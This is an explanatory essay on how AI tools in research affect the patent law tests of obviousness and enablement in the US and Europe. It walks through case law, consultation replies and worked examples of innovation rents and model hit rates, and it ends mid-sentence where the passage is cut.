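# AI-assisted invention: the patent test of obviousness and who profits from innovation

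## How patent law decides what is obvious, and what an innovation rent is

A patent is a state-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in most countries twenty years from the application. A patent office refuses a patent if the invention, though new, would have been obvious to an ordinary skilled worker in its field. That worker's tools have changed. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026) describes drug-discovery models that design new molecules and predict their potency and selectivity, with far less human work at the early stage than older software needed. If ordinary workers have such help, more inventions may count as obvious, and some may have no human inventor. Either result would affect who can own new technology and who profits from it.

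### What a patent gives and what it asks for

A patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner controls, are the part that matters most in court. A competitor's product infringes only when it fits the words of a claim. Applicants therefore want broad claims, and the requirements of patent law mostly serve to narrow them.

Novelty is the easiest requirement to meet. A claim lacks novelty only if a single earlier source already contains all of it. The sources that count are the prior art, meaning everything made available to the public before the filing date. *Inventive step* (2024), a European Patent Academy training text for examiners, gives the example of a razor with four blades. It is new if earlier razors had at most three, but there is no merit in adding one more. The requirement of non-obviousness, which European law calls inventive step, prevents a patent on such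 a razor. Enablement requires the applicant, in return for the patent, to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it without undue experimentation, so that anyone can do so once the patent expires.

The US Supreme Court's *Graham et al. v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City et al* (1966) explains why a state should offer this bargain by drawing on the views of Thomas Jefferson, who helped run the first American patent board. Jefferson saw no natural right to an invention. He thought an idea belongs to one person only while that person keeps it secret, and that once shared it spreads without leaving the first person any poorer. Society may therefore offer or withhold an exclusive right as an inducement, and Jefferson would not have offered one for small details or obvious improvements. The Court concluded that a patent test must single out the inventions that nobody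 would have devised or disclosed "but for the inducement of a patent". On this view, an obvious invention should not need the financial reward of a patent, because ordinary workers would soon have reached it anyway.

### The American test

Section 103 of the US Patent Act bars a patent on an invention if, given the prior art, the invention as a whole would have been obvious before the filing date to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". American lawyers shorten this phrase to PHOSITA; a plainer name is the skilled person.

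The Supreme Court applied this idea in *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), when it struck down a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, calling the change the work of a skilful mechanic and not of an inventor. Congress wrote the rule into law in 1952 and added that how someone made an invention does not count against its patentability. According to the reviser's note, printed in the US Code (2011), it does not matter whether the invention came from long toil or a flash of genius. On the same reading, the inventor's use of an AI model should not matter under section 103. AI does affect the test by changing the prior art and what can be expected of the ordinary worker, who is assumed to have the tools available on the filing date.

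*Graham* set the procedure that American examiners and judges still follow. They first determine what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it, and what level of skill is ordinary in the field. From those facts, they draw a legal conclusion about whether the claim is obvious. They can also consider evidence such as commercial success, the failure of others, or a long-felt but unmet need. The patent in *Graham* covered a spring clamp that let the shank of a plow give way when it hit a rock. The inventor had swapped the positions of the shank and the hinge plate, and argued that this let the shank flex along its whole length. The Court thought that anyone of ordinary skill who wanted more flex would have immediately seen that they should swap the two parts.

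For the level of skill there is a list. The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), part of the US patent office's manual, takes five factors from *In re GPAC*, a 1995 decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases:

- the type of problems that workers in the field meet
- the solutions that the prior art already offers
- how rapidly innovations arrive
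- how sophisticated the technology is
- how much education active workers have

A case need not involve all five factors, and one may outweigh the rest. Meara (2002), in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art*, counted six such factors in the court's decisions and complained of "remarkably little guidance" about them. The five factors in *GPAC* do not include the worker's tools. AI could naturally be considered under two of them, the speed of innovation and the sophistication of the technology. Ni notes that in *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025) the Federal Circuit accepted a skilled person with access to machine learning.

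In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered how much imagination the skilled person has. The Federal Circuit had strictly required challengers to show some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine known elements. The Supreme Court accepted the insight behind this requirement but rejected its strict application. It described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can draw inferences and combine the teachings of several patents. A combination of familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious when its results are predictable. A solution can also be obvious because it was obvious to try. If the field has a problem to solve and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, a skilled person has good reason to work through them.

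The USPTO's *Examples of Basic Requirements of a Prima Facie Case of Obviousness* (2024) limits "obvious to try" to solutions with a reasonable expectation of success, meaning enough predictability to make trying them obvious. Expecting success is different from having a reason to try, as the litigation over the stomach drug omeprazole shows. Pill makers had coated the drug so that it would not break down too early. The patentee discovered that the coating reacted with the drug and degraded it, and put a second layer between them. Adding a layer was easy, and nothing in the evidence suggested that a skilled person would have expected it to fail. The Federal Circuit still held the claim non-obvious because the prior art had not recognised the flaw, so nobody had a reason to pay for another layer. A tool that predicts outcomes well would raise the expectation of success across a field, but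 it would do little to make a claim like this one obvious unless it also revealed the flaw.

Once the patent office has granted a patent, anyone who challenges it carries the burden of proof. In November 2026, the Federal Circuit let stand claims to hand-held virtual-reality viewers because Google had not proved them obvious (Esfandiari, 2026, *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Findings That Google Failed to Prove VR Viewer*).

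### The European test

The European Patent Office (EPO) starts from nearly the same sentence. Under Article 56 of the European Patent Convention an invention involves an inventive step if it is not obvious to a skilled person in view of the prior art. The EPO's method is more regimented, though. In what it calls the problem-solution approach, as the European Patent Academy teaches it, the examiner answers five questions in order:

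1. What is the closest prior art, the single most promising starting point?
2. How does the claim differ from it?
3. What technical effect does that difference have?
4. What technical problem corresponds to that effect?
5. Would a skilled person who started there and wanted to solve that problem have found it obvious to arrive at the claimed invention?

The point of the drill is to hold back hindsight, because almost any invention looks easy to someone who already knows the answer.

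The answer to the fourth question can affect whether an invention looks obvious. The European Patent Academy's intermediate-level training text *Inventive step* (2024) gives the example of an electric toothbrush whose only new feature is a low-charge indicator. If the examiner frames the problem as how to indicate that the battery is nearly empty, the problem contains its own solution and the invention looks more obvious than it should. If the problem is how to improve the power source, so many answers are possible that no single one looks obvious. The right problem is how to keep the toothbrush from running out of power, which is broader than the first and narrower than the second.

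The fifth question is whether the skilled person would have modified the closest prior art as the applicant did, not just whether they could have. Under the EPO's *Could-would approach*, part of its examination guidelines, the examiner must find something that would have prompted the change, even implicitly, in the expectation of some improvement or advantage. Carpmaels' *AI and inventive step* (2026), a law firm's note, extends this test to AI. The skilled person must have been likely to use an AI tool, and then to pick the claimed solution from its output. The second part matters because a model's ability to generate ten thousand designs shows only that a skilled person could have reached each of them.

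The EPO's *Person skilled in the art* gives Europe's skilled person average knowledge and ability, access to all of the prior art, and the means for whatever routine work and experimentation is normal in the field. The skilled person can be a research team where teams are the norm. So once the use of an AI tool becomes normal in a field, the skilled person has that tool, with no change in the rule. The passage applies the same level of skill to inventive step and to sufficient disclosure, the European counterpart of enablement. A skilled person with the AI tools ordinary in the field would thus find more inventions obvious and would also need less teaching to carry out the rest.

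The Unified Patent Court, a newer court that hears patent disputes for a group of EU countries, set out its own approach to inventive step in two appeal decisions of 25 November 2025. The approach looks similar to the EPO's, but Managing IP's *Inventive step at the UPC* warns that the similarity is deceptive.

### One pedal through both tests

The invention in *KSR* was a car pedal. In older cars, the accelerator pedal controls the throttle by pulling a cable. In the 1990s, manufacturers began to control the throttle by computer, which requires a sensor to detect the pedal's position. Designers had also built pedals that slide towards or away from the driver. Steven Engelgau claimed an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor on its support. The sensor responds to a pivot that stays in place while the pedal slides.

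Every part of Engelgau's invention was already public. Asano's patent described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot but no sensor. Another patent described a sensor on a pivot in the pedal assembly, and Smith, in a third, advised mounting the sensor on a part that does not move so that its wires would not chafe. Rixon's patent covered an adjustable pedal with the sensor in the footpad, where the wires did chafe. Chevrolet had sold trucks with add-on sensors since 1994. The patent office had not seen Asano's patent, and it allowed Engelgau's claim because of the fixed pivot.

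The first two inquiries under the American test were quick, because Asano's pedal had everything in the claim except the sensor, and sensors were for sale. The trial court put ordinary skill at a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, plus familiarity with pedal controls. The Federal Circuit refused to find the claim obvious on the record before it. Asano had been trying to keep the force needed to press the pedal constant, and the judges saw no reason why a designer with a different aim would look to his pedal. In KSR, the Supreme Court found this unrealistic and held the claim obvious. The industry was moving to computer-controlled throttles, so any pedal maker had a reason to upgrade existing pedals. The Court reasoned that a designer would put the sensor on the pedal assembly, on a part that does not move, and that the pivot was the most obvious such part.

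The European questions lead to the same conclusion. Take Asano's pedal as the closest prior art. Engelgau's claim adds a sensor on the support, so the engine's computer receives the pedal's position from a sensor that stays still. The problem is then how to make Asano's pedal work with a computer-controlled throttle. Asking how to mount a sensor on the pedal's fixed pivot would include the solution in the problem. A skilled designer would have made the change, because the market provided the incentive and Smith showed where to put the sensor. Engelgau could reply that Rixon's pedal, which already had a sensor, was a better starting point. The claim would still fail, because under the EPO's guidelines one feasible starting point that leads to the invention is enough for a refusal.

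So the two tests give the same result for the pedal. They may differ in harder cases, because the European search for a prompt is closer to the motivation requirement that the Supreme Court loosened, although the EPO accepts common knowledge as a prompt.

### What an innovation rent is

An innovation rent is profit from an innovation above what was needed to bring it about. Suppose a firm can spend $4 million on developing a quieter pump, a sum that already includes an ordinary return for its investors, and has an even chance of success. The project is worth starting only if a working pump would bring in at least $8 million, because income from successful projects must also cover the cost of failed ones. Without a patent, rivals would copy the pump within a year and the firm would bring in only $3 million, so it wouldn't start the project. With a patent, a working pump would bring in $20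 million, and the innovation rent would be the $12 million above the $8 million needed.

If AI cuts the development cost to $1 million and the odds stay the same, the firm needs to make only $2 million. A year's head start would bring in $3 million, so the firm would develop the pump without a patent. If the patent office grants one anyway, the firm still makes $20 million, of which $18 million is rent. The patent accounts for $17 million of the firm's income, and the public gets nothing in return except perhaps a clearer description of the pump. Under Jefferson's inducement theory, the office should refuse a patent in this case.

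However, the test matches the theory only loosely, because examiners judge how much skill an invention took, while the theory is about how much money it took. Ni collects estimates of the research and development cost of a new drug that range from $314 million to $4.46 billion. By an industry count, only 12 percent of the candidates that enter clinical trials win US approval. An enormous profit on one successful drug may therefore contain little rent once the cost of the failures is subtracted. And if AI makes the molecule easy to find, the trials will still cost as much, so a drug could be obvious to design and yet never reach patients without some exclusive right.

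A firm can also earn such a rent without a patent, through secrecy, lead time or complementary assets. Secrecy works best for methods used inside a factory, because a buyer can take a product such as a pump apart to see how it works. It doesn't stop a rival who finds the same method independently from using it. Lead time is the head start a firm has before copies arrive, and it is how the firm earned its $3 million. Complementary assets are whatever else a firm needs to profit from an idea, such as data, computing power, factories, trials and distribution. A firm that controls them can profit even from an idea that everybody has, so refusing a patent doesn't eliminate the rent, which may go instead to whoever owns the factory.

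### Three kinds of AI-related patent

The term "AI patents" can mean three things. Patents on AI technology cover AI itself, such as a new way to train a model. Patents on AI-assisted inventions cover anything, such as a battery or a hinge, that a human conceived with help from AI. In US law, conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in the inventor's mind. Patents on AI-generated inventions would cover things for which the AI would count as the inventor if it were a person, but the rule is that an inventor must be human.

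AI-assisted inventions are easily confused with AI-generated ones. Baker Botts' *Patent Obviousness In The AI Era* (2025) describes AI-assisted inventions as those "where AI was used in the design process", which would also fit an invention with no human conception in it. Inventions in AI technology itself are a third category. Counts of patents on them show who is building AI, but very little about how many batteries and hinges were invented with its help. The question of obviousness can arise for any of the three, but the dispute over the skilled person's tools is mainly about AI-assisted inventions, because ordinary workers with the same tools might have reached them too.

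How high should the bar for a patent be once the ordinary worker in a field has AI? Wherever it is set, will the innovation rents go to the people who invent, the firms that own the models and the factories, or the countries where those firms are based?

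## The case for judging obviousness against a researcher who uses AI

The simplest way to adjust the test is to give the skilled person the AI tools that ordinary workers in the field already use. Abbott, in *Everything Is Obvious*, a 2019 article in the UCLA Law Review, begins there and follows the idea until there may be nothing left to patent. Ryan Abbott is a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, and the argument goes roughly like this:

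1. The skilled person represents the average worker in a field, so the standard should change as average workers change.
2. Computers already make those workers more knowledgeable and more capable.
3. Some machines can invent, and in some fields using them will become the standard way to do research.
4. The average worker will then routinely produce things that would earn a patent today.
5. Patents on routine results restrict competition and reward what would have happened anyway.
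6. The skilled person should therefore be a worker using an inventive machine, or the machine itself.
7. Machines will keep improving, perhaps without limit, so one day every invention may be obvious.

### From a better-equipped worker to a machine

Basing the standard on real workers would be close to existing law. Abbott would add a sixth factor, "technologies used by active workers", to the five from *GPAC*, and applies it to *Mobil Oil v. Amoco Chemicals*, a 1991 case about compounds that refineries use as catalysts. One side's expert said the skilled person would have a bachelor's degree, the other's said a doctorate, and the court settled on a master's degree with two or three years of experience. Abbott imagines the same chemist with a computer that holds details of every catalyst in every field. The computer can't design a catalyst alone, but it can test a design along with a set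 of variations. If a catalyst similar to the claimed one were already used to make ammonia, this chemist might well have tried it, and the patent claim could fail.

Judging obviousness against a researcher who uses AI does not require a machine that invents. Abbott (2019) defines an inventive machine as software that would count as the inventor if it were a person. The examples include a neural-network system whose output received a patent in 1998 and a program that designed an antenna for a NASA mission in 2006. Abbott conceded that in 2019 human researchers were still the norm in every field. The forecast that machines would displace them rests partly on cost. Recruiting and training another researcher is expensive, but once software outperforms the average researcher, a firm can copy it for almost nothing.

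Abbott would prefer to treat the machine itself as the skilled person, because the machine would be doing the inventing. But Abbott acknowledges that a standard based on a person using the machine might be simpler to administer and would give the same result. Treating the machine as the skilled person therefore has no practical advantage, and it would have to be reconciled with a statute that refers to "a person having ordinary skill in the art".

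AI would also expand what the skilled person is assumed to have read. American law judges obviousness only against "analogous" prior art, which comes from the inventor's own field or is reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem, because no real worker could follow every field. Software can search all of them, so Abbott would modify or abolish the limit. An electrical engineer's claim might then fail because of a combination that includes a discovery in medicine or cooking. A challenger would still have to show separately why someone would use that discovery, since being able to find it is not a reason to use it.

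It is much less certain that this standard would lead to a world without patents. An invention is obvious only if the ordinary tool would have reached it, and an applicant may have something better. Abbott names three ways an applicant could still meet the higher standard: an insight that standard machines could not easily recreate, a more powerful machine, or data that others lack. Perritt, another legal scholar, replies that flashes of insight will stay patentable. Everything would become obvious only if standard machines matched the best ones and also covered every unusual question that someone might think to ask. Abbott offers this only as a possibility, and the earlier steps in the argument do not establish more than that. One can reject it and still accept that obviousness should be judged against a skilled person who uses AI.

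### What the courts have accepted

The best support in case law comes from biotechnology. The Federal Circuit's *In re Kubin* (2009) concerned Marek Kubin and Raymond Goodwin's application for a patent on the gene for NAIL, a protein on the surface of the immune cells that fight tumours and viruses. Valiante's earlier patent had described the same protein under another name. It disclosed an antibody that recognises the protein and a five-step protocol for isolating the gene, but not the gene's sequence. A well-known laboratory manual explained the cloning techniques.

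Kubin and Goodwin argued that the earlier sources left out part of the work. The court replied that they had claimed the gene and not a method of finding it, and that Valiante's protocol would have led any skilled person to the claimed DNA. Their own application described the necessary steps as "standard biochemical methods" and cited the same manual, which weakened their argument. They had also discovered that NAIL binds to another protein, CD48, but the court gave them no credit for this because the binding was a property NAIL already had.

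*Kubin* departed from *In re Deuel* (1995), in which the same court had treated a general method of isolating DNA as essentially irrelevant to whether a particular DNA molecule was obvious. After *Kubin*, the existence of such a method counts, as *Research Discoveries after Kubin* (Vensko and Ferguson, 2010) explains. The court applied "obvious to try" to a field that lawyers had long regarded as unpredictable, because by 2009 the field's techniques had made this kind of result predictable.

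IPWatchdog's *AI and the Level of Ordinary Skill*, a practitioner's article of January 2025, applies the reasoning in *Kubin* to AI. The judges in that case relied on the "well-known and reliable nature" of cloning techniques, and the article argues that courts should likewise recognise how routine AI tools have become, however complex or unpredictable the underlying technology looks. The parallel is good where a model is reliable at the task in question. But in *Kubin* the protein was known, and a competent laboratory that followed the protocol would end up with the DNA that encodes it. AI-assisted invention often has no such fixed result, and a chemist who asks a model for a molecule that blocks an enzyme may end up with any of a great many.

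At that time, according to IPWatchdog, the Federal Circuit had issued no opinion directly on AI and the level of skill. Two months later, it decided *AliveCor v. Apple*. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Escapes Watch Ban as Court Nixes Heart-Monitor Patents* (2025) reported that the opinion is precedential, which means it binds later cases. Ni reads the court as having "explicitly endorsed" a skilled person with access to machine-learning algorithms. The full opinion, in FindLaw's *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, does not support so broad a reading.

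AliveCor's patents covered wearable devices that detect an irregular heartbeat. A light sensor in a smartwatch tracks the pulse, and when something looks wrong the device prompts the wearer to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Some claims add that the device finds the irregularity "using a machine learning algorithm", without specifying a kind. Apple challenged these claims with a 1997 paper on a machine-learning classifier for ECG signals and a 2012 paper on using machine learning to reduce false alarms in intensive care. The patent office's appeal board held that a skilled person would have found it obvious to use such methods with a known wrist monitor, and the Federal Circuit agreed.

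Machine learning was thus a component of the claimed product. A designer who knows that a heart monitor can contain a classifier is in the same position as the designer in *KSR* who knew that a pedal can carry a sensor. The opinion does not discuss a designer who uses machine learning to come up with the monitor. Its ruling on expertise even weighs against judging obviousness by a researcher who uses AI. AliveCor complained that Apple's expert, who had long experience with tools for detecting heart conditions, knew too little about machine learning. The board answered that for claims this general, advanced skills in computer science and machine learning were "not prerequisites" for the skilled person, and the court saw no error in that.

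*AliveCor* is good authority that adding unspecified machine learning to a known device can be obvious, but it does not support judging inventions against a researcher who invents with AI. Supporters of that standard have to rely on *Kubin*, the *GPAC* factors and, in Europe, the EPO's account of the skilled person.

### What a better hit rate does to the legal question

Suppose a chemist is looking for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and 1 percent of the plausible candidates do so. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance that a single test fails is 0.99 and the chance that 20 in a row fail is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one success is therefore

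1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

Now suppose a model selects the candidates, and 20 percent of those it selects work. The same 20 tests give

1 − 0.80^20 ≈ 99%.

The chemist would need 69 tests for an even chance of finding something without the model, but only four with it. An 18 percent chance of success without the model hardly looks like a reasonable expectation of success, while a 99 percent chance with it does. If such a model is ordinary equipment, a skilled person would now undertake the search with confidence. This is the strongest practical reason for taking the tools into account, because anyone who judged obviousness without considering them would treat the result as a surprise when nobody in the field was surprised.

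The 99 percent figure does not settle the legal question, because it describes a batch of 20 tests, and each single test still fails four times out of five. A chemist without the model could also reach a 90 percent chance of at least one success by running 230 tests. Whether success was to be expected therefore depends on how much testing counts as routine, which will differ between a field with robotic laboratories and one in which each test takes a month. The USPTO's standard of enough predictability to make trying obvious does not specify a probability of success or an amount of testing.

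The arithmetic also assumes that the model's errors are independent, which they may not be. A model might do well on half of all enzymes, with 39 percent of its candidates working, and badly on the other half, with only 1 percent working. Its average hit rate would still be 20 percent, but a chemist who couldn't tell in advance which kind of enzyme this was would have only about a 59 percent chance of success in 20 tests. A model's average benchmark score can therefore overstate what a skilled person would have expected in a particular project. The chemist must also have had grounds for that expectation before seeing the result. If nobody had measured the model's hit rate by the filing date, a later measurement can show that the chemist would probably have succeeded, but not that the chemist had grounds to think so.

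A harder problem is that the model could lead to a molecule that works without leading to the one in the claim. Suppose that 1,000 molecules would block the enzyme and the model is equally likely to lead to any of them. Twenty tests at a 20 percent hit rate yield four successes on average, so the chance that a given claimed molecule is among them is about 0.4 percent. For a new compound, American courts usually ask whether a chemist would have selected a particular known compound and modified it into the claimed one, with a reasonable expectation of similar or better properties. *Daiichi Sankyo v. Matrix* (2010), which Abbott cites, applies this standard. A challenger who shows only that the model would have found some molecule that works has not met it. The problem did not arise in *Kubin*, because the known protocol led to the claimed DNA.

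Someone who takes the inducement theory seriously will find this unsatisfying. If any chemist with an ordinary subscription can have a working molecule within a month, the public gains little from the disclosure of this one, even if nobody else was likely to find the same structure. The purpose of the rule therefore suggests refusing a patent that the rule, as usually applied, would allow. Judging obviousness against a skilled person who uses AI narrows this gap between purpose and practice but doesn't close it. The gap is smallest when the claim covers every molecule that does the job, because finding any one of them would count against the claim, and widest when it covers a single structure.

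Nor does a high hit rate supply a reason to begin, which is what the challengers lacked in the omeprazole litigation.

### Which AI the skilled person should have

People who agree that the skilled person should have AI still disagree about which AI, and the choice can decide a case. If the model that most laboratories use has a hit rate of 5 percent and the best one on the market has 20 percent, the chance of at least one hit in 20 tests is 64 percent with the first and 99 percent with the second.

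The version of this standard that fits existing law most easily assumes a researcher with an ordinary AI tool. IPWatchdog favours this version and would consider what is reasonably available to ordinary practitioners, not capabilities that only elite institutions have. Haque, Rose and DeSetto (2024), in *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI*, reach a similar position for different reasons. They argue that generative AI owes much of its ability to data that the public supplied, and that people should be able to use what such tools easily produce without fearing an infringement suit. One of their examples is a 2019 project in which a generative model helped to find potent inhibitors of a disease-related enzyme in three weeks. They also think that the obviousness test spares the patent office a hopeless inquiry into how much of an invention came from a human. If anyone in the field could have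 got the result from a common tool, the office can refuse the patent regardless of whether a human or an AI thought of it.

It is hard to find out which AI tool is ordinary in a field. Ni doubts that anyone can identify an average or representative model when developers keep the models and their training data opaque. Abbott would require applicants to disclose when a machine did an inventor's share of the work, so that the patent office can count such cases in each field. Haque and colleagues criticize the USPTO's existing disclosure policy for relying on applicants to volunteer information against their own interest. The same objection applies to Abbott's proposal, because an applicant who reports heavy use of AI helps make later patents in the field harder to get, including the applicant's own.

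One reform Ni reviews would assume that the skilled person has the best available model. This has some merit. The law already presumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, which no real person does, so it could as easily presume the use of any tool on the market. The reform would also avoid arguments about market shares. But patent law has always combined complete knowledge with ordinary ability, and the best model counts as ability. A laboratory that could not afford that model would have its work refused as obvious because a richer one could have done it quickly. And if the best model is secret, the ordinary worker could not have used it.

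Judging obviousness against a skilled team addresses a different weakness, which is that a good chemist may not know how to run, adjust or check a model. The EPO already allows a team where teams are normal, and Abbott mentions a 2012 English appeal in which the court imagined a group of scientists from immunology, molecular biology and protein chemistry. Adding a machine-learning specialist would be a small step. American courts may never have explicitly adopted the team, although most American patents now name more than one inventor. This standard specifies who operates the AI but not which AI they have, so it works best combined with the ordinary tool.

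Abbott's own version would use specific machines. If one system had 35 percent of the market for catalyst research and another had 20 percent, Abbott would test against both and refuse a patent only if the invention was obvious to both. Testing against the leader alone would be unfair to its users, because inventions made with it would be the most likely to look obvious. If each system had an independent 60 percent chance of reproducing the invention, Abbott's rule would lead to a refusal 36 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent under a rule that refused a patent if the invention was obvious to either system.

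This approach is attractive because someone could actually run the test. Abbott suggests giving the machine all the prior art and other public data, and perhaps a day to answer, with the limits depending on how researchers in the field work. A machine that produces half-random output would eventually recreate almost anything, so the test would prove nothing without a time limit. The test would also require access to the machine. Abbott thinks the patent office would have to contract with the developer, and that a court might find it unreasonable to demand access from a company that was not a party to the case. Abbott therefore considers expert testimony about what the machines can do more practical for now.

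### Models that have already seen the answer

If a patent office uses a current model to judge an application filed three years ago, the model's training data may include the application itself, because offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing. The data may also include articles about the product and rivals' attempts to improve on it. If the model then produces the claimed invention, it may be reproducing its training data. Deleting the application from that data would not be enough, because later papers may present its central idea as common knowledge.

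Human examiners have the same difficulty, since they read the application before they decide whether the invention was obvious. For models, a patent office might solve the problem by keeping dated copies of the common ones for its examiners. This would put into practice a benchmark that Haque and colleagues discuss, the "average" AI at the time of filing. A copy whose training ended before the filing date cannot have learned the invention from the application, an assurance that no human expert can offer. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, would be the easiest to keep. Developers of closed models would have to agree to preserve old versions for many years, because a patent can end up in court long after its filing date.

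A dated copy of a model will have stopped training some time before the filing date, so the examiner would have to supply the prior art that appeared in between. A badly framed question is a bigger risk. If the question contains part of the solution, as in the toothbrush example, it introduces hindsight even though the model has no data from after the filing date. If the question is too vague, the answer may be useless, and the examiner may wrongly conclude that the invention was beyond the skilled person. Framing the problem carefully would matter even more here than it does with human judges.

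A newer model may also reason better than anything available at the filing date, even if it was trained only on old documents. Using it would mean judging the invention against an ability that no ordinary worker had. IPWatchdog advises applicants to demand evidence that a capability was available and in routine use at the relevant time. Such evidence could come from manuals, published methods and surveys of what laboratories had bought. For most cases in the near future, it will probably be more useful than rerunning the problem on a model.

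### Fewer patents, and perhaps broader ones

A more capable skilled person helps applicants as well as hurting them, because enablement becomes easier to satisfy. Abbott says little about this, noting only that the skilled person also matters for enablement and that applicants should not have to explain how an AI arrived at an invention so long as the invention itself is enabled. Easier enablement could considerably affect the breadth of claims.

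In the enzyme example, an inventor discovers that blocking the enzyme stops a disease, which nobody had suspected, and claims a whole family of molecules that block it. The application describes ten of them. At a hit rate of 1 percent, a reader who wanted an eleventh would have to make and test 100 candidates on average, and a court might well call that undue experimentation and limit the inventor to something close to the ten. At 20 percent, the reader would need to test only five on average, so the broad claim would look enabled even though the inventor had taught nothing more.

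The same model would have made the whole family obvious if the skilled person had known which enzyme to block. Where the inventive part is a discovery that the model doesn't supply, AI makes the rest of the family easy to reach without making the claim more obvious. A stricter test may therefore leave fewer but broader patents, and the owner of a broad one could charge everyone who later uses a model to find a better molecule in the same family. That would shift innovation rents towards whoever makes the early discovery, which weakens the assumption that a stricter test simply leaves more for the public. This is a deduction from how the two requirements fit together, and how much it matters will depend on how courts treat such claims.

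American law also limits the breadth of claims by requiring an adequate written description, as *Kubin* shows. The claim covered DNA for any protein that binds CD48 and is at least 80 percent identical to a stretch of 200 amino acids, so up to 40 of them could differ. The application gave two DNA sequences but no example of a protein with an altered stretch. The patent office's appeal board rejected the claim for inadequate written description as well as for obviousness, because the inventors had not identified which amino acids could change without destroying the binding. A reader with a good AI model might now predict quickly which ones could. But written description depends on whether the application shows that the inventors themselves possessed what they claimed, and a reader's ability to make that prediction is poor evidence that they did.

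## The case for keeping the test as it is

Courts have never needed a special doctrine for the calculator or the electron microscope. They assumed the skilled person had such tools once ordinary workers did, and many lawyers expect the same to happen with AI. Romm (2021), in *Putting the Person in PHOSITA*, argues that AI is a tool like any other, so if inventors in an industry widely use it, courts and the patent office should expect the skilled person to have used it too. For ordinary tools, this leads to the same result as the standard that IPWatchdog favours. Romm objects to the proposed additions, such as a duty to disclose the use of AI. Romm allows one exception, for AI with human-like intelligence, which seemed more distant in 2021 than it does now.

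Some defenders of the test go further than Romm and hold that AI should not affect the level of skill at all. That position is much harder to defend, and several of the usual arguments for leaving the test alone support only Romm's milder one.

### "The manner in which the invention was made"

The last sentence of section 103 provides that patentability "shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was ...". Congress added it in 1952 because of *Cuno Engineering v. Automatic Devices* (1941), in which the Supreme Court struck down a patent on a car's cigar lighter that switched itself off by thermostat. The Court wrote that a new device must reveal "the flash of creative genius, not merely the skill of ...". Some lower courts and writers took this to mean that judges should consider the inventor's state of mind, so that an inventor who worked by patient trial and error might fare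 worse than one who had been inspired. In *Graham*, the Court accepted that Congress had meant to abolish any such test, but insisted that the phrase had only ever been a rhetorical flourish.

The last sentence of section 103 therefore prevents a judge from rejecting a chemist's patent on a molecule because finding it by asking a model was too easy. Some proposals that the patent office has received are also hard to reconcile with that sentence. The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that in a consultation the year before, some commenters, including the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, wanted the office to treat any AI contribution to an invention as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant could show otherwise. Under either rule, the same molecule could be patentable if a chemist found it by hand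 and unpatentable if a model suggested it.

The last sentence of section 103 does not limit what tools the skilled person has, including AI. The rest of the section concerns what would have been obvious to somebody who did not make the invention. Suppose two chemists independently arrive at the same molecule, one in a week with an AI model and the other after two years at the bench. Either both claims are obvious or neither is, depending on what an ordinary chemist could have done at the filing date. The second chemist may lose a patent because other people had a good tool, but this is no harsher than the existing rule for someone who spends two years reinventing something already described in an obscure journal.

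Romm uses the same distinction to argue against a duty to disclose AI use. If applicants must report whether they used AI, examiners may hold those who used it to a higher standard than others in the same field, which would bring the inventor's method back into the test. The worry is reasonable, but the patent office could address it by collecting the reports for statistics and keeping them from examiners.

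### What the patent office asked, and the replies

On 30 April 2024 the USPTO asked the public 15 questions, with answers due by 29 July. Six dealt with the skilled person. The office asked whether the "person" has to be human, how it should find out which AI tools are in common use, and whether the limit to analogous prior art still makes sense. It also asked how to judge the expectation of success when an AI system's output is partly random. The office announced no new practice in the notice and took no position. The USPTO's *Impact of the proliferation of AI on prior art and PHOSITA* (2024) announced a public session on 25 July for spoken comments.

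The Intellectual Property Owners Association defended existing law in *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024) and saw no need to amend the Patent Act. The association has more than 125 member companies, and its directors include executives of Amgen, Pfizer and Google. In its view, an AI tool could count towards the level of skill if people in the field had access to it and used it frequently when the applicant filed. Procedures for proving this already exist, because an examiner who relies on common knowledge must make specific findings and let the applicant respond.

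The association was less convincing on how to show that a tool is in common use. It suggested borrowing the rule for publications, which count as prior art if an interested person could have found them with reasonable diligence. Under that rule, a thesis on a library shelf can be prior art even if nobody reads it. Frequency of use is a better measure, because a model that anyone could download would pass the publication test even if too few people in the field ran it for it to count as ordinary equipment.

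The association also wanted proof that the model had not been trained on anything later than the filing date, which matters only if a challenger runs the model. It would keep the limit to analogous art, which Abbott would loosen, because making a distant reference easier to find does not give the skilled person a reason to look for it.

Drug companies raised more practical objections. According to Ni, Amgen argued that a skilled person with AI would have extraordinary rather than ordinary skill. PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, wrote that AI use in drug discovery was recent and still highly experimental, and that companies had adopted it unevenly across areas of technology. PhRMA's points are facts about 2024 that an examiner can take into account under the existing test. They would justify a lower level of skill only in fields where they are still true.

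Amgen compares a chemist who has AI with one who has no help. But a chemist with a mass spectrometer can also do what no unaided chemist could, and the law does not treat that as extraordinary, because most chemists have one. Amgen's view has better support in *Standard Oil v. American Cyanamid*, a 1985 Federal Circuit decision cited by the Intellectual Property Owners Association. The court described the skilled person as someone who follows conventional wisdom and does not set out to innovate, whether by extraordinary insight or by patient and often expensive systematic research. Using a model to screen millions of compounds, as in an example from IPWatchdog, looks a lot like systematic research. Yet the 1985 description fits poorly with the "ordinary creativity" of *KSR*, and with *Kubin*, where the court expected the skilled person to carry out a whole cloning protocol. The research also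 doesn't need much patience if it takes days, as in IPWatchdog's example.

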